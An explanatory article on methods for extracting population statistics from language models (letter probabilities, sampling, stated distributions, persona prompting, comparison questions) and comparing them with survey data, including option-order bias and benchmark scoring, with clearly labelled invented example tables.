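# Comparing the Beliefs a Language Model Encodes with Population Statistics

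## What is being compared with what?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program is good at predicting what comes next in a very large collection of writing. Much of that writing is about people, including who votes for whom, who works as a nurse and who owns a home. The finished model therefore contains implicit estimates of how common these things are and among whom. Researchers can extract these estimates as probabilities and compare them with surveys and official statistics on the same people. "Encoded belief" means whatever a model's probabilities, statements or internal states imply about a population, though whether "belief" is the right word remains open.

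### How a language model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model might assign "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". The model computes these probabilities before it writes anything. To write, it draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with newly computed probabilities. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different answers.

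In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) turn such probabilities into a figure about people. Their example question is whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with two lettered answers. Suppose the model gives the letter for "yes" a probability of 0.01 and the letter for "no" 0.03, with the rest spread over tokens that are not valid answers. The share for "yes" among the valid answers is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. There are other ways to get a distribution from a model, and they do not all give the same figure.

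Answers drawn from a model also depend on the temperature, T, a setting that controls how often less probable answers are drawn. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At a temperature of 1, a quarter of the valid answers in the marijuana example are "yes". At 0.7, the value Argyle and colleagues used, the share falls to about 17%, and close to zero the program almost never answers "yes". The model is the same in all three cases, so a count of its answers partly reflects the temperature chosen.

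A base model is one trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may continue with another question, because lists of questions are common in writing. To make an assistant, developers train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, which produces an instruction-tuned model. This extra training shifts the probabilities. In a base model, 25% is roughly an estimate of how often a text like this one would continue with "yes", but in an instruction-tuned model it also depends on which responses the developers encouraged. Neither kind of training guarantees that the number equals the share of sixteen-year-olds who have used marijuana. Wu and Xiao (2026) make the general point in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* that the probability of a single respondent giving an answer and the share of people who give it are different quantities, and that only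 a check against data can show that they agree.

### How a survey arrives at a share

The population statistic is also an estimate. A survey covers only a sample of the population, and some groups are more likely than others to be included, sometimes by design. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, runs a standing group of respondents called the American Trends Panel. It recruited extra Hispanic adults in 2019, extra Black adults in 2022 and extra Asian adults in 2023 to describe those groups more accurately (Pew Research Center, 2026). Counting every respondent equally would then give these groups too much influence on national figures, so statisticians weight the responses. A respondent's weight is roughly the number of people in the population that the respondent represents. The estimated share of people giving an answer is the total weight of the respondents who gave it divided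 by the total weight of all respondents.

A reference survey, meaning the real survey against which a model's figures are compared, is the best available account of the population, but it has errors of its own. Statisticians can calculate the error that comes from chance in drawing the sample. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) has 5,119 respondents and a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.4 points, and unequal weights widen it. Margins are much larger for subgroups. A group of 500 has a margin of about 4.4 points even before weighting, and the difference between two such groups has a margin of about 6.2. These margins don't include errors from people who never join a panel or who misreport what they do. In the Pew survey, 87% of the sampled panelists responded, but the response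 rate was 3% after accounting for refusals at recruitment and for dropouts. A three-point gap between the model and the survey in a small subgroup may therefore mean nothing.

### An invented example

Suppose a survey asks adults about their education and whether they volunteered in the past year, and a researcher gets the model's figures for the same groups. Every number in this table is invented.

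| Highest education | Share of adults | Volunteered, survey | Volunteered, model | Group and volunteered, survey | Group and volunteered, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School only | 40% | 20% | 35% | 8% | 14% |
| Some college | 30% | 30% | 30% | 9% | 9% |
| Degree | 30% | 40% | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| All adults | 100% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

The marginal distribution of volunteering, P(Y), covers all adults, whatever their education. In the survey, 29% volunteered and 71% did not. The conditional distribution, P(Y|X), covers only people who share a characteristic, such as graduates, 40% of whom volunteered. The joint distribution, P(X,Y), gives the share of all adults with each combination of education and volunteering. Each joint probability equals the conditional probability times the group's share of all adults. Graduates are 30% of adults, so 0.40 × 0.30, or 12%, of adults both have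 a degree and volunteered.

An association is a difference in an outcome between groups. In the survey, graduates are 20 percentage points more likely to volunteer than people with only a school education, but in the model they are 15 points less likely. This change in direction is called a sign reversal. An association can also be expressed as an odds ratio, which is one group's odds divided by the other's. A group's odds are the share who volunteer divided by the share who do not. The odds ratio for graduates relative to the school-only group is about 2.7 in the survey and 0.46 in the model, where 1 would mean no association.

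The bottom row does not show that the model has the direction wrong, because the marginals agree exactly. Average error does not reliably show it either. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the smallest share of probability that must move to make them equal, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the gap between the two percentages. Averaged over the groups, weighted by size, the model's TV is 12 points. A second model that put the groups at 50%, 60% and 70% would be off by 30 points in every group, yet it would have the direction right. The mean baseline, which ignores education and forecasts the overall 29% for every group, has an average error of about 7 points, lower than that of either model.

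Real differences are noisier than these, so a definition of reversal needs a threshold. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) considers only pairs of groups whose survey answers differ by at least 5 points, where the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. It counts a difference as reversed when the model's difference passes the same test with the opposite sign, as reproduced when it passes with the same sign, and as missed when the model shows no clear difference.

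The problem with marginals applies to any pair of variables. Wu and Xiao give the example of people who have both credit-card debt and a car loan, which matters for studying financial vulnerability. If 45% of people had credit-card debt and 35% had a car loan, the share with both could be anywhere from 0% to 35%.

### Three questions that run together

What share of graduates volunteer? That is a question about the population, and the survey answers it within its margin of error.

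A researcher can measure what a model's output states or implies about graduates by asking for a percentage, which yields a stated distribution, or by reading the next-token probabilities after a question about a graduate. Both methods use the model as a source of information about other people.

In persona prompting, the researcher tells the model to answer as a person with listed characteristics, such as a degree, runs it many times and counts the answers. The counts measure the model's sampling behaviour, with the model now acting as a respondent rather than an informant.

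People often confuse these questions by taking an answer to one as an answer to another. A model could correctly state that 40% of graduates volunteer, yet answer "no" every time it is asked to play a graduate. "No" is the better guess about any single graduate, but a representative sample of a thousand graduates would include about 400 who say "yes". Whether real models show such a gap, and how large it is, must be tested, and the result depends partly on the prompt's wording. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts prompts that describe a respondent in the third person with prompts that ask for an answer "as" that person, and suggests that the third-person form may make a model less likely to adopt the role.

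### From word associations to simulated voters

Comparisons of this kind predate chatbots. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) used word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. The embedding, GloVe, was trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. For each of 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues measured how much closer its word was to words such as "woman" and "sister" than to words such as "man" and "brother", then compared this score with the percentage of women in the occupation in 2015 US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

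That correlation is striking for a program that was not designed to learn about the labour market, but *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a lower one, 0.57, for a similar comparison with UK employment statistics. A high correlation also does not show whether the embedding reflects the statistics or the stereotypes about them. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) tested embedding scores against both the real make-up of occupations and people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female each one is. When both were included in the analysis, the ratings still predicted the scores but the real proportions did not. Stereotypes and statistics overlap so heavily here that a model could learn the stereotypes and appear to know the statistics. Embedding scores are also not probabilities, so they can rank occupations correctly without implying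 any particular share of women.

Generated text provides actual frequencies. In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) had the smallest version of GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI, complete sentences such as "The woman works as a…", varying gender together with ethnicity, religion, sexuality, politics or a first name. They collected 396,000 completions at the default settings and compared the jobs with 2019 US labour data. Within a given job, GPT-2's split between men and women was fairly close to the real one, but less skewed. It overstated women's share by 8.7 percentage points on average in jobs where they hold less than a quarter of posts, and understated it by 6.5 in jobs where they hold more than three quarters.

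Reversing the conditional, to look at jobs within a gender, gives a different result. GPT-2 concentrated women in a few jobs. It assigned 11% of women to nursing, against about 4% in reality, and its five most common jobs for women covered 41% of them, against 17% for the real top five. P(woman | nurse) and P(nurse | woman) are different quantities, so a model can match one well and the other badly. To calculate P(woman | nurse), Kirk and colleagues also needed real population shares, because they had prompted GPT-2 equally often for every group.

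Argyle and colleagues made that kind of substitution into a method. They worked with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, and treated it as holding a joint distribution over votes V and personal backgrounds B:

P(V, B) = P(V|B) P(B)

The second factor, P(B), is the mix of backgrounds in the training text, and people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters. "Out of One, Many" corrects for this with "silicon sampling", which takes P(B) from a survey and only P(V|B), the probability of a vote given a background, from the model. It turns the profiles of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, into short first-person descriptions and has GPT-3 continue from each one.

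Suppose a model's conditional figures match the survey in the invented table exactly, but its training text comes 70% from graduates, 20% from people with some college and 10% from people with school only. It would put volunteering at 36%, and weighting its conditional figures by the true group sizes would correct this to 29%. The same correction doesn't help the model in the table, because its error is in P(Y|X). Argyle and colleagues say that the method works as long as GPT-3 models the conditional distribution well.

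Their evidence that it did was encouraging but had a weakness. They gave GPT-3 up to ten facts about each respondent and recorded the probability that it would complete "In 2016, I voted for" with the Republican or the Democrat. GPT-3's average for Donald Trump in 2016 was 43.2%, compared with 47.7% in the ANES. The Republican figures for GPT-3 and the ANES were 39.1% and 40.4% for 2012, and 47.2% and 41.2% for 2020, after GPT-3's training text ended. The predicted vote matched the reported one for 85% to 89% of respondents. But the ten facts included party and ideology, which already reveal most people's votes. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans. Among pure independents, whose votes had to be predicted from the other facts, it was 53% in 2020, barely better than chance.

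In a further test, GPT-3 received eleven of a respondent's survey answers and predicted the twelfth. Argyle and colleagues used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, to compare the strength of association between pairs of items in the human data and in GPT-3's predictions. The average difference was only −0.026. This is good evidence about the strength of the associations but no evidence about their direction, because Cramér's V has no sign. In the invented table, V is 0.18 for the survey and 0.14 for the model, so the two appear to agree fairly well even though their associations run in opposite directions.

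### Why anyone makes the comparison

Kirk and colleagues were auditing for bias, where a close match with population figures can still be a problem. If women hold most secretarial jobs, a model that reproduces this is accurate, but it may also carry the pattern into software that screens job applicants. Kirk and colleagues leave open whether a model should reflect such inequalities or correct for them. An auditor can use the population figures to measure how far the model departs from current conditions, but someone still has to decide whether those conditions are the right standard.

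Plečko and colleagues were testing language models' knowledge. Most tests of language models use questions with a single right answer, such as what the capital of England is, but the answer to many practical questions is a distribution. Their example is a tired 45-year-old woman, a non-smoker with a body mass index of 29, who asks a chatbot for the baseline probability that she has diabetes. She needs an answer that matches the health surveys, and a reversed association between weight and diabetes would mislead her.

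The fastest-growing use is the simulated respondent. Companies now sell synthetic panels to market researchers, and Wu and Xiao name Simile, which offers simulated populations for research on products and prices. In 2026, Pew tested the idea by building "digital twins" of its own panelists. It gave a model each panelist's demographic profile and earlier answers, then had the model fill in new questionnaires as that person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that these synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

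## How is a conditional distribution read out of a model?

Researchers can get a model's figure for one group, such as the share of graduates who volunteer, in several ways. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, ask the question many times and count the answers, or ask for the figure directly. They can also ask for the shares of all the answers at once, or have the model play a series of individual graduates. A newer method infers an association from many comparison questions without estimating the shares.

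### Reading the answer letters

The most common method turns the survey question into multiple choice and stops just before the model writes its answer. The prompt describes the group, asks the question and lists the options with letters. The researcher then reads the next-token probability of each letter and divides it by the total for all the valid letters:

P̃(y | x) = p(letter of y) / Σ p(letter of each valid answer)

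The tilde marks the model's figure rather than the population's. Plečko and colleagues used this calculation in their marijuana example to convert 0.01 and 0.03 to 25% and 75%.

After the division, the figures no longer show that the two letters held only 4% of the probability between them. The other 96% went to tokens that don't answer the question. A model that always replied with a letter, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, would produce the same final figures. At 4%, the figures describe only the rare cases in which the model replies with a letter, so the total probability on the valid letters is worth reporting too.

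Reading an answer from the first token is less reliable with instruction-tuned models, because they often start a reply with words such as "My answer is". *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities in such models do not match the answers they write out, and *Look at the Text* (2024) gives an example from Llama 2 7B Chat. Reading the first token made more sense for early base models, which followed instructions too poorly for their written answers to be usable. One workaround is to start the model's reply with the opening words and read the probabilities of the answer letters that follow. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) includes this among the eight methods it compares.

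The prompt also has to specify which population the question is about. A 50-year-old man's chance of earning more than $50,000 depends on the country and the year, so there is no single correct figure to compare with unless the prompt gives both. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) therefore first tell the model that the data come from a 2018 survey of US residents, then list the person's characteristics and ask the question.

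Access is the main practical limit. Anyone running an open-weight model can see every next-token probability, but companies that host closed models often reveal few or none. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens when Ahnert and colleagues wrote, so an option outside the top 20 had no reported probability. The method also needs answers that fit in one token. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, studied travellers' choices among 300 US airports. They estimate that scoring every three-letter airport code would take 300 to 900 passes through the model for a single distribution.

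*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a method that doesn't use answer letters. It computes the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer, such as "very important", rescales these probabilities to add up to 100%, and averages over paraphrases. This avoids any preference for a letter, but a common phrase can still score higher than a rare one that means the same thing.

### Bias towards a letter or a position

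A model may favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list. The usual correction is to ask the question with the options in every order and average the results. With k options there are k! orders, which is 2 for two options, 24 for four and 120 for five. Plečko and colleagues use every order when there are at most 120, and a random sample of 120 when there are more. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews these methods and describes one that needs only k prompts per question. It rotates the list one step at a time, so that each option appears once in each place.

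Averaging can also pull the estimate toward 50%. Suppose a model would give "yes" a probability of 10% if letters had no influence, but its preference for A multiplies the odds of whichever answer carries that letter by nine. The model then gives "yes" 50% when it is labeled A and about 1% when it is labeled B. The average is about 26%, which favors neither letter but is still far from 10%. A model that always picked A would average exactly 50% on every yes-or-no question.

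An even split after averaging can therefore mean either that the model treats the answers as equally likely or that letter bias has masked whatever else it encodes. In this example, averaging the log odds would recover the 10%, as would calibration, which measures the bias on a prompt with no real content and divides it out.

### The census experiment

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave the best-known demonstration of the problem in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They asked 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, education, health insurance and income. In the paper's final version, the models range from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and GPT-4. The prompts described no particular group, so the results are marginal distributions. The reference data were the answers of about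 3.2 million people.

They first measured the spread of the answers with normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when every option is equally likely. In the census data, the spread depends heavily on the question. Americans divide almost evenly by sex, while most answer "no" when asked if they have given birth in the past year. A base model's entropy was much the same for both questions, and it rose with the size of the model. This suggested that something other than the content of the questions was driving the answers.

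The main cause was a tendency to choose the letter A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define A-bias as the probability of choosing A, averaged over all orders of the answers, minus 1/k, the probability that an unbiased model would choose A from k answers. On a two-option question, a model that always chose A would score 0.5. Every model had substantial A-bias, and those with up to a few billion parameters often chose A almost every time. Instruction tuning made little difference.

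In these prompts A was always the first option, so a preference for the first position would have looked the same as a preference for the letter A. To separate the two, the researchers shuffled the letters and positions independently, 3,000 times per question. Both biases were present for most questions. The letter had the stronger effect, especially in small models, and the effect of position shrank more as models grew. When the researchers replaced the letter B with I, small models favoured I instead, probably because "A" and especially "I" often begin English sentences. Using letters that are about equally common in English reduced the letter bias somewhat but strengthened the position bias.

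Averaged over orders, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, at every model size. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions, but only those of the larger models were clearly closer to the census. Even GPT-4's answers, the closest, were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models' opinions were closest to those of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later undermined this finding about whom models represent. They found that, in the same surveys, these groups' own answers were the closest to an even split among the answer options, so a model that answered at random would also have matched them best.

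The last test compared joint distributions. Each model filled in 100,000 whole questionnaires, or 500 for GPT-4 because of the cost, answering one question at a time with its earlier answers included in the prompt. A classifier trained on equal numbers of real and generated questionnaires told them apart more than 90% of the time for every model, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.8 between the two joint distributions.

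This is strong evidence that the questionnaires were unrealistic, but it doesn't show that every relationship in them was wrong, since a classifier can succeed by relying on a few badly skewed answers. It is also compatible with the better results of Argyle and colleagues, because they had GPT-3 predict a missing answer from a real person's other answers, while the models in the census test conditioned on their own earlier answers.

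### What later work found

The letter probabilities could still contain information despite the even splits. In 2024 Cruz and colleagues, a team with two of the same authors, gave 17 models ten facts about each person and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000, averaging over both answer orders. The base version of Llama 3 70B produced probabilities clustered around 50%, but it gave the high earner the higher probability in 86% of pairs of one high and one low earner, compared with 50% for guessing. A base model can therefore get the direction of a difference right while greatly understating its size.

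Instruction tuning had the opposite effect on the letter probabilities. Many tuned models gave probabilities near 0 or 1 even when the facts left the outcome very uncertain. The letter probabilities from a base model and its tuned version can therefore imply very different gaps between groups, even though the two models rank people about equally well.

Newer models still show letter and order effects, but these vary. Didenko and colleagues' review cites a 1,000-question test with correct answers spread evenly over four letters. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C, at 32.3%. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate bias towards "No" on yes-or-no questions in all the open models it tested, though larger and instruction-tuned versions were usually less biased. Shuffling the options does not remove a preference for the word "No". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical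 Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) still reports extreme leanings on yes-or-no questions among current instruction-tuned and reasoning models.

Option order can also change results on individual questions while barely changing the overall figures. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the options in a test of social bias and recorded whether the model answered or chose "unknown". Using a single fixed order changed the overall share of "unknown" by only 0.21 percentage points, but the result for 7.8% of individual questions depended on the order. Those differences could affect question-by-question comparisons between groups.

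The way a model gives its answer affects how much the order of the options matters. Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million simulated survey responses with ten open models. They varied the order of the options and whether they were labeled with letters, then measured how well the responses agreed on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 when reading the first token and 0.74 when having the model write out one of the permitted answers.

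### Counting repeated answers

Where a company hides the probabilities, a researcher can run the same question n times and use the share of runs that give each answer. This needs nothing but the model's text. It does introduce sampling error, just as in a survey. For a true share p, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 100, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.05, or about 10 percentage points, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true share from about 40% to 60%. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,070 runs. Comparing two groups with the same precision takes more runs per group because both estimates have errors. With 100 runs each, the margin on the difference is about 14 points, and reducing it to 5 takes about 770 runs per group. Plečko and colleagues decided against counting answers over repeated runs for OpenAI's closed models because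 it would have multiplied their costs at least a hundredfold.

More runs make the biased figure more precise but don't remove letter or order bias. Spreading the runs over different orders and wordings is better, since repeating one prompt soon stops helping. In one analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability score only from 0.347 to 0.365.

Sampling a model repeatedly can produce almost no variation. Huang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B 300 times to name a destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. At a temperature of 0.2, every answer was Chicago O'Hare. At 1.0, 97% of answers were O'Hare and 3% were Midway, Chicago's other airport. These percentages accurately measure the model's sampling behaviour, but they would be an implausible description of where people fly. When the researchers instead asked the same model for a distribution,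 about 20 responses together covered some 35 airports.

Another variant, which needs fewer queries, is to request many answers in a single reply. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) had models write a string of 30 letters, each standing for one person's answer. Because the sample is so small, even 30 perfect random draws from each true distribution would have missed it by an average total variation distance (TV) of 0.115. The answers also aren't independent, because the model's earlier letters are part of its input when it writes the next one.

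### Asking for a probability

The researcher can also ask the model directly how likely the outcome is for a person in a given group, which usually takes one prompt per group. Cruz and colleagues ask for a number between 0 and 1, start the model's answer with "0." and take the most probable digit for each of the two decimal places, which gives a figure such as 0.37.

Plečko and colleagues use multiple choice again. Their 22 options are 0%, twenty bands of five points each, and 100%. They take the option whose letter is most probable and use the midpoint of its band, so "0%–5%" becomes 2.5%. The letters now stand for shares of the population instead of individual answers, but a preference for certain letters could still affect the result, and the researchers don't vary the order here. The bands also hide small differences, since estimates of 31% for one group and 34% for another both become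 32.5%.

Free-form numbers can have a similar problem. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that when models state confidence in their own answers, they mostly choose multiples of five, usually between 80% and 100%. If they round population shares the same way, 33% and 37% both become 35%. Separate questions can also produce contradictory figures, because a model's answers for "yes" and "no" need not add up to 100%.

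### Asking for the whole distribution

A researcher can ask a model in a single prompt for the shares of all the answers, and the model might reply with 25% for A, 20% for B, 45% for C and 10% for D. The result is a stated distribution. This method works with closed models and with questions that have many possible answers.

The output usually needs some cleaning. Huang and colleagues rescaled the shares to sum to one, converted badly formatted airport names to standard codes where they could, and discarded the rest. Ahnert and colleagues instead restricted what the model could write, so that every reply had a valid format.

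A stated distribution also changes from one request to the next, particularly for rare answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave 19 destinations from Indianapolis a share above zero in its first reply, and the total reached 32 after 20 replies. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the total rose from 29 to 100. The most popular destinations settled after far fewer replies, so one request may be enough for the main answers to a survey question but not for an uncommon one.

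A model's stated distribution can differ from its next-token probabilities. Meister and colleagues told models how often a biased coin landed heads and asked for a flip. The next-token probabilities were often far from the figure in the prompt, while the stated distributions stayed close to it. The choice of method also affects how models rank. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared stated distributions with simulated answers on nine tasks and found a correlation of only 0.51 between the two rankings. Centaur-70B, a model specialised in human behaviour, came second on simulated answers and last on stated distributions. Some newer benchmarks therefore use both methods, such as *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which asks models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 for single answers and for distributions.

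### Playing many individuals

Persona prompting estimates a figure for a group by averaging the answers of simulated people, each with a separate profile. If the method gives a full distribution for each person, Ahnert and colleagues use it. Otherwise, they count the person's single answer as 100% for the chosen option.

The profiles normally contain more than the characteristic of interest, and this affects the result. If X is having a degree and Z stands for everything else in the profile, the group's figure is

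P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z | X)

where the sum runs over all the values of Z. Suppose 30% of younger graduates and 50% of older ones volunteer, and the two groups are equally large. The figure for all graduates is 40%. If 80% of the profiles describe younger graduates, it comes out at 34%, even if the model is exactly right about both groups. Silicon sampling guards against this by taking the profiles from real respondents, whose survey weights the researcher can then apply.

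The larger problem is that a simulated person may give the same answer every time. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran GPT-4o 50 times on each of 100 combinations of persona and opinion question. For 57 of the combinations, all 50 answers were identical. When this happens, variation within a group comes mostly from differences between the profiles, and the simulation does not reproduce disagreement between real people with the same profile.

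Jang and colleagues found that order bias can be used as a partial remedy. They randomly varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, with 36 possible combinations. This cut the average TV distance to the real survey from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra computation, whereas random changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

Almost any added noise would improve on answers that never vary, so the lower error alone is weak evidence that shuffling brings out real information. The researchers therefore also checked which way the answers moved. In two open models, the pooled answers shifted towards the distribution that the same model stated when asked, and ended up closer to it than to an even split. This suggests that shuffling did bring out some real information, though nobody has yet explained why it works.

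### Inferring an association from comparisons

A model asked for a correlation may only repeat a number from one study in its training text. The answer also doesn't show whether the model relies on that relationship when it answers other questions. *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by asking the model about similarity and working out the correlation from its choices. The paper tests the method on lung disease and multiple sclerosis with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025.

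Each question involves three invented patients. For example, a question might use two lung measurements: FEV1, the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, and DLCO, which measures how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood. Patient 1's FEV1 is half a standard deviation below average, Patient 2's is half a standard deviation above, and Patient 3's is exactly average, so FEV1 gives no reason to match Patient 3 with either of the others. The prompt then adds that Patient 3 has a high DLCO. If the model treats the two measurements as positively related, this should make it more likely to match Patient 3 with Patient 2.

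The researchers vary both of Patient 3's values from 1.4 standard deviations below the average to 1.4 above, in steps of 0.2. That makes 225 combinations, with three to six answers for each. They then fit a logistic regression, a standard model for two-way choices:

P(Patient 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁F + β₂D)))

Here F and D are Patient 3's FEV1 and DLCO. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the influence of one unit of DLCO relative to one unit of FEV1. A steady preference for Patient 1 or Patient 2 would mostly affect β₀ rather than this ratio, which is an advantage over reading letters.

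The ratio isn't yet a correlation, because it also depends on the spread of each measurement and on how heavily the model weights indirect evidence. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure with the measurements swapped, multiply the two ratios, take the square root and give the result the sign of the slopes. For example, ratios of 0.60 and 0.54 have a product of 0.324, so the implied correlation is about 0.57.

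For FEV1 and DLCO, the actual estimate was 0.72. The correlations for multiple sclerosis were weaker, and the largest was 0.40. The estimates varied less than the replies to direct questions. When the researchers asked for the same correlation 50 times, the replies typically had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3. For air pollution and total lung capacity, the replies clustered around one positive and one negative value, so asking only once could have given either sign.

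Steady results can still be inaccurate, and the researchers judged these by clinical plausibility instead of comparing them with patient data. Their prompts also told the model that measurements tend to be correlated, which may have encouraged it to use the second measurement. The mathematics assumes that the model combines the two measurements as a statistician would and that their relationship is linear. Even if both assumptions hold, swapping the measurements cancels the difference in spread but not the weights. Under the study's own formulas, the remaining weights make the correlations look weaker than they are but don't change their sign.

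Even stable, plausible-looking correlation estimates can be impossible in combination. DLCO has an implied correlation of 0.67 with FEV1/FVC, a measure of airflow obstruction, and of 0.75 with total lung capacity. Those two values require the correlation between FEV1/FVC and total lung capacity to be at least slightly positive, but the estimate is −0.55, so no group of patients could have all three correlations.

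The table compares the six methods. Costs are for one question about one group unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letters | Next-token probabilities | One prompt per order of the options: k for a rotation, k! for all orders | Relative probabilities of the answers, assuming the model replies with a letter |
| Repeated sampling | Text output | About 100 runs for a margin of 10 points, 1,070 for 3 points | Sampling behaviour at the chosen temperature |
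| Stated probability | Text output; next-token probabilities for some versions | Usually one prompt | The model's stated figure for one outcome |
| Stated distribution | Text output | One prompt, or about 20 if rare answers matter | The model's stated shares for all the answers |
| Persona prompting | Text output and realistic profiles | At least one prompt per profile, often 100 or more | The average answer of simulated individuals |
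| Comparison questions | Text output | At least 1,350 answers per pair of variables in the design of Kabus and colleagues | An implied correlation, without any shares |

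## How close do the elicited figures come to survey figures?

Plečko and colleagues took their marijuana question from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule) that they built to measure how close a model's share for a group comes to the true one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested in 2024 that AI offers a universal way to approximate distributions, but statistical theory implies that the data needed to learn a distribution can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

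### The benchmark

The benchmark uses ten datasets about the United States, most of them from 2022 or 2023. They include the American Community Survey, official figures on occupations and arrests, and surveys of household finances, political views, drug use and health. The researchers used these to make 75 tasks with one conditioning variable, such as home ownership by age group, heart attacks by state or party affiliation by income. Another 94 tasks, drawn from only four of the datasets, have two to five conditioning variables and a yes-or-no outcome. One example is diabetes by age, education, sex, race and income.

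For the tasks with one variable, the researchers counted respondents, using the survey weights. Five variables would divide even a large survey into groups too small to count reliably, so for the tasks with more variables they estimated the shares with LightGBM, a machine-learning method. They tested each estimate on respondents left out of the fitting, but the reference figures for these tasks are still predictions.

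The distance between the model's figures and the survey's is

D = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ |P(y | x) − P̃(y | x)|

For each group x, this adds up the gaps between the two shares over all the answers y, then averages the totals over the groups, weighted by size. Statisticians call it an L1 distance, and it is twice the average total variation distance (TV). The model in the volunteering table, with an average TV of 12 points, would have a distance of 0.24.

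A distance of 0.24 could be good or bad depending on the question, so the researchers convert distances into scores from 0 to 100. A model gets 0 if it does no better than a guess made without any knowledge of the groups. One such guess gives every answer the same probability. For yes-or-no outcomes in the larger tasks, another is 0% for everyone if fewer than half of people have the outcome, and 100% otherwise. The score uses whichever guess is closer to the survey.

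The top of the scale allows for sampling error. The researchers use the bootstrap: they repeatedly draw a new sample of the same size from the survey's own respondents, with replacement, and measure how far its figures are from the original ones. A score of 100 corresponds to the distance that only 5% of the new samples exceed, because a model that close is statistically indistinguishable from the survey. Between the two ends of the scale, the score falls linearly with distance. The formula in the paper is slightly simpler and puts 100 at a distance of zero, which makes little difference for the largest surveys.

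### What a score can conceal

Suppose an illness affects 10% of younger adults and 30% of older adults, and the two groups are the same size. The table compares six forecasts by their average error, in percentage points, and their score from the simpler formula. All the numbers are invented.

| Forecast | Younger | Older | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey (true shares) | 10% | 30% | – | – |
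| Uniform guess | 50% | 50% | 30 | 0 |
| "No" for everyone | 0% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| Mean baseline | 20% | 20% | 10 | 50 |
| Model A | 35% | 35% | 15 | 25 |
| Model B | 25% | 45% | 15 | 25 |
| Model C | 25% | 15% | 15 | 25 |

Model A's error is half that of the uniform guess, but only because 35%, the figure it gives for both groups, is closer than 50% to the overall rate. It captures none of the difference between the groups. Model B gets the difference exactly right but puts both levels 15 points too high. Model C wrongly shows the older group as healthier. All three score 25, so a reader cannot tell from the score alone which kind of model produced it.

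The mean baseline is closer to the survey figures than any of the models, even though it uses no information about age. But it has the advantage of taking the overall rate of 20% from the survey itself. A model has to estimate both the overall rate and the differences between age groups, and an error in either can make it less accurate than the baseline.

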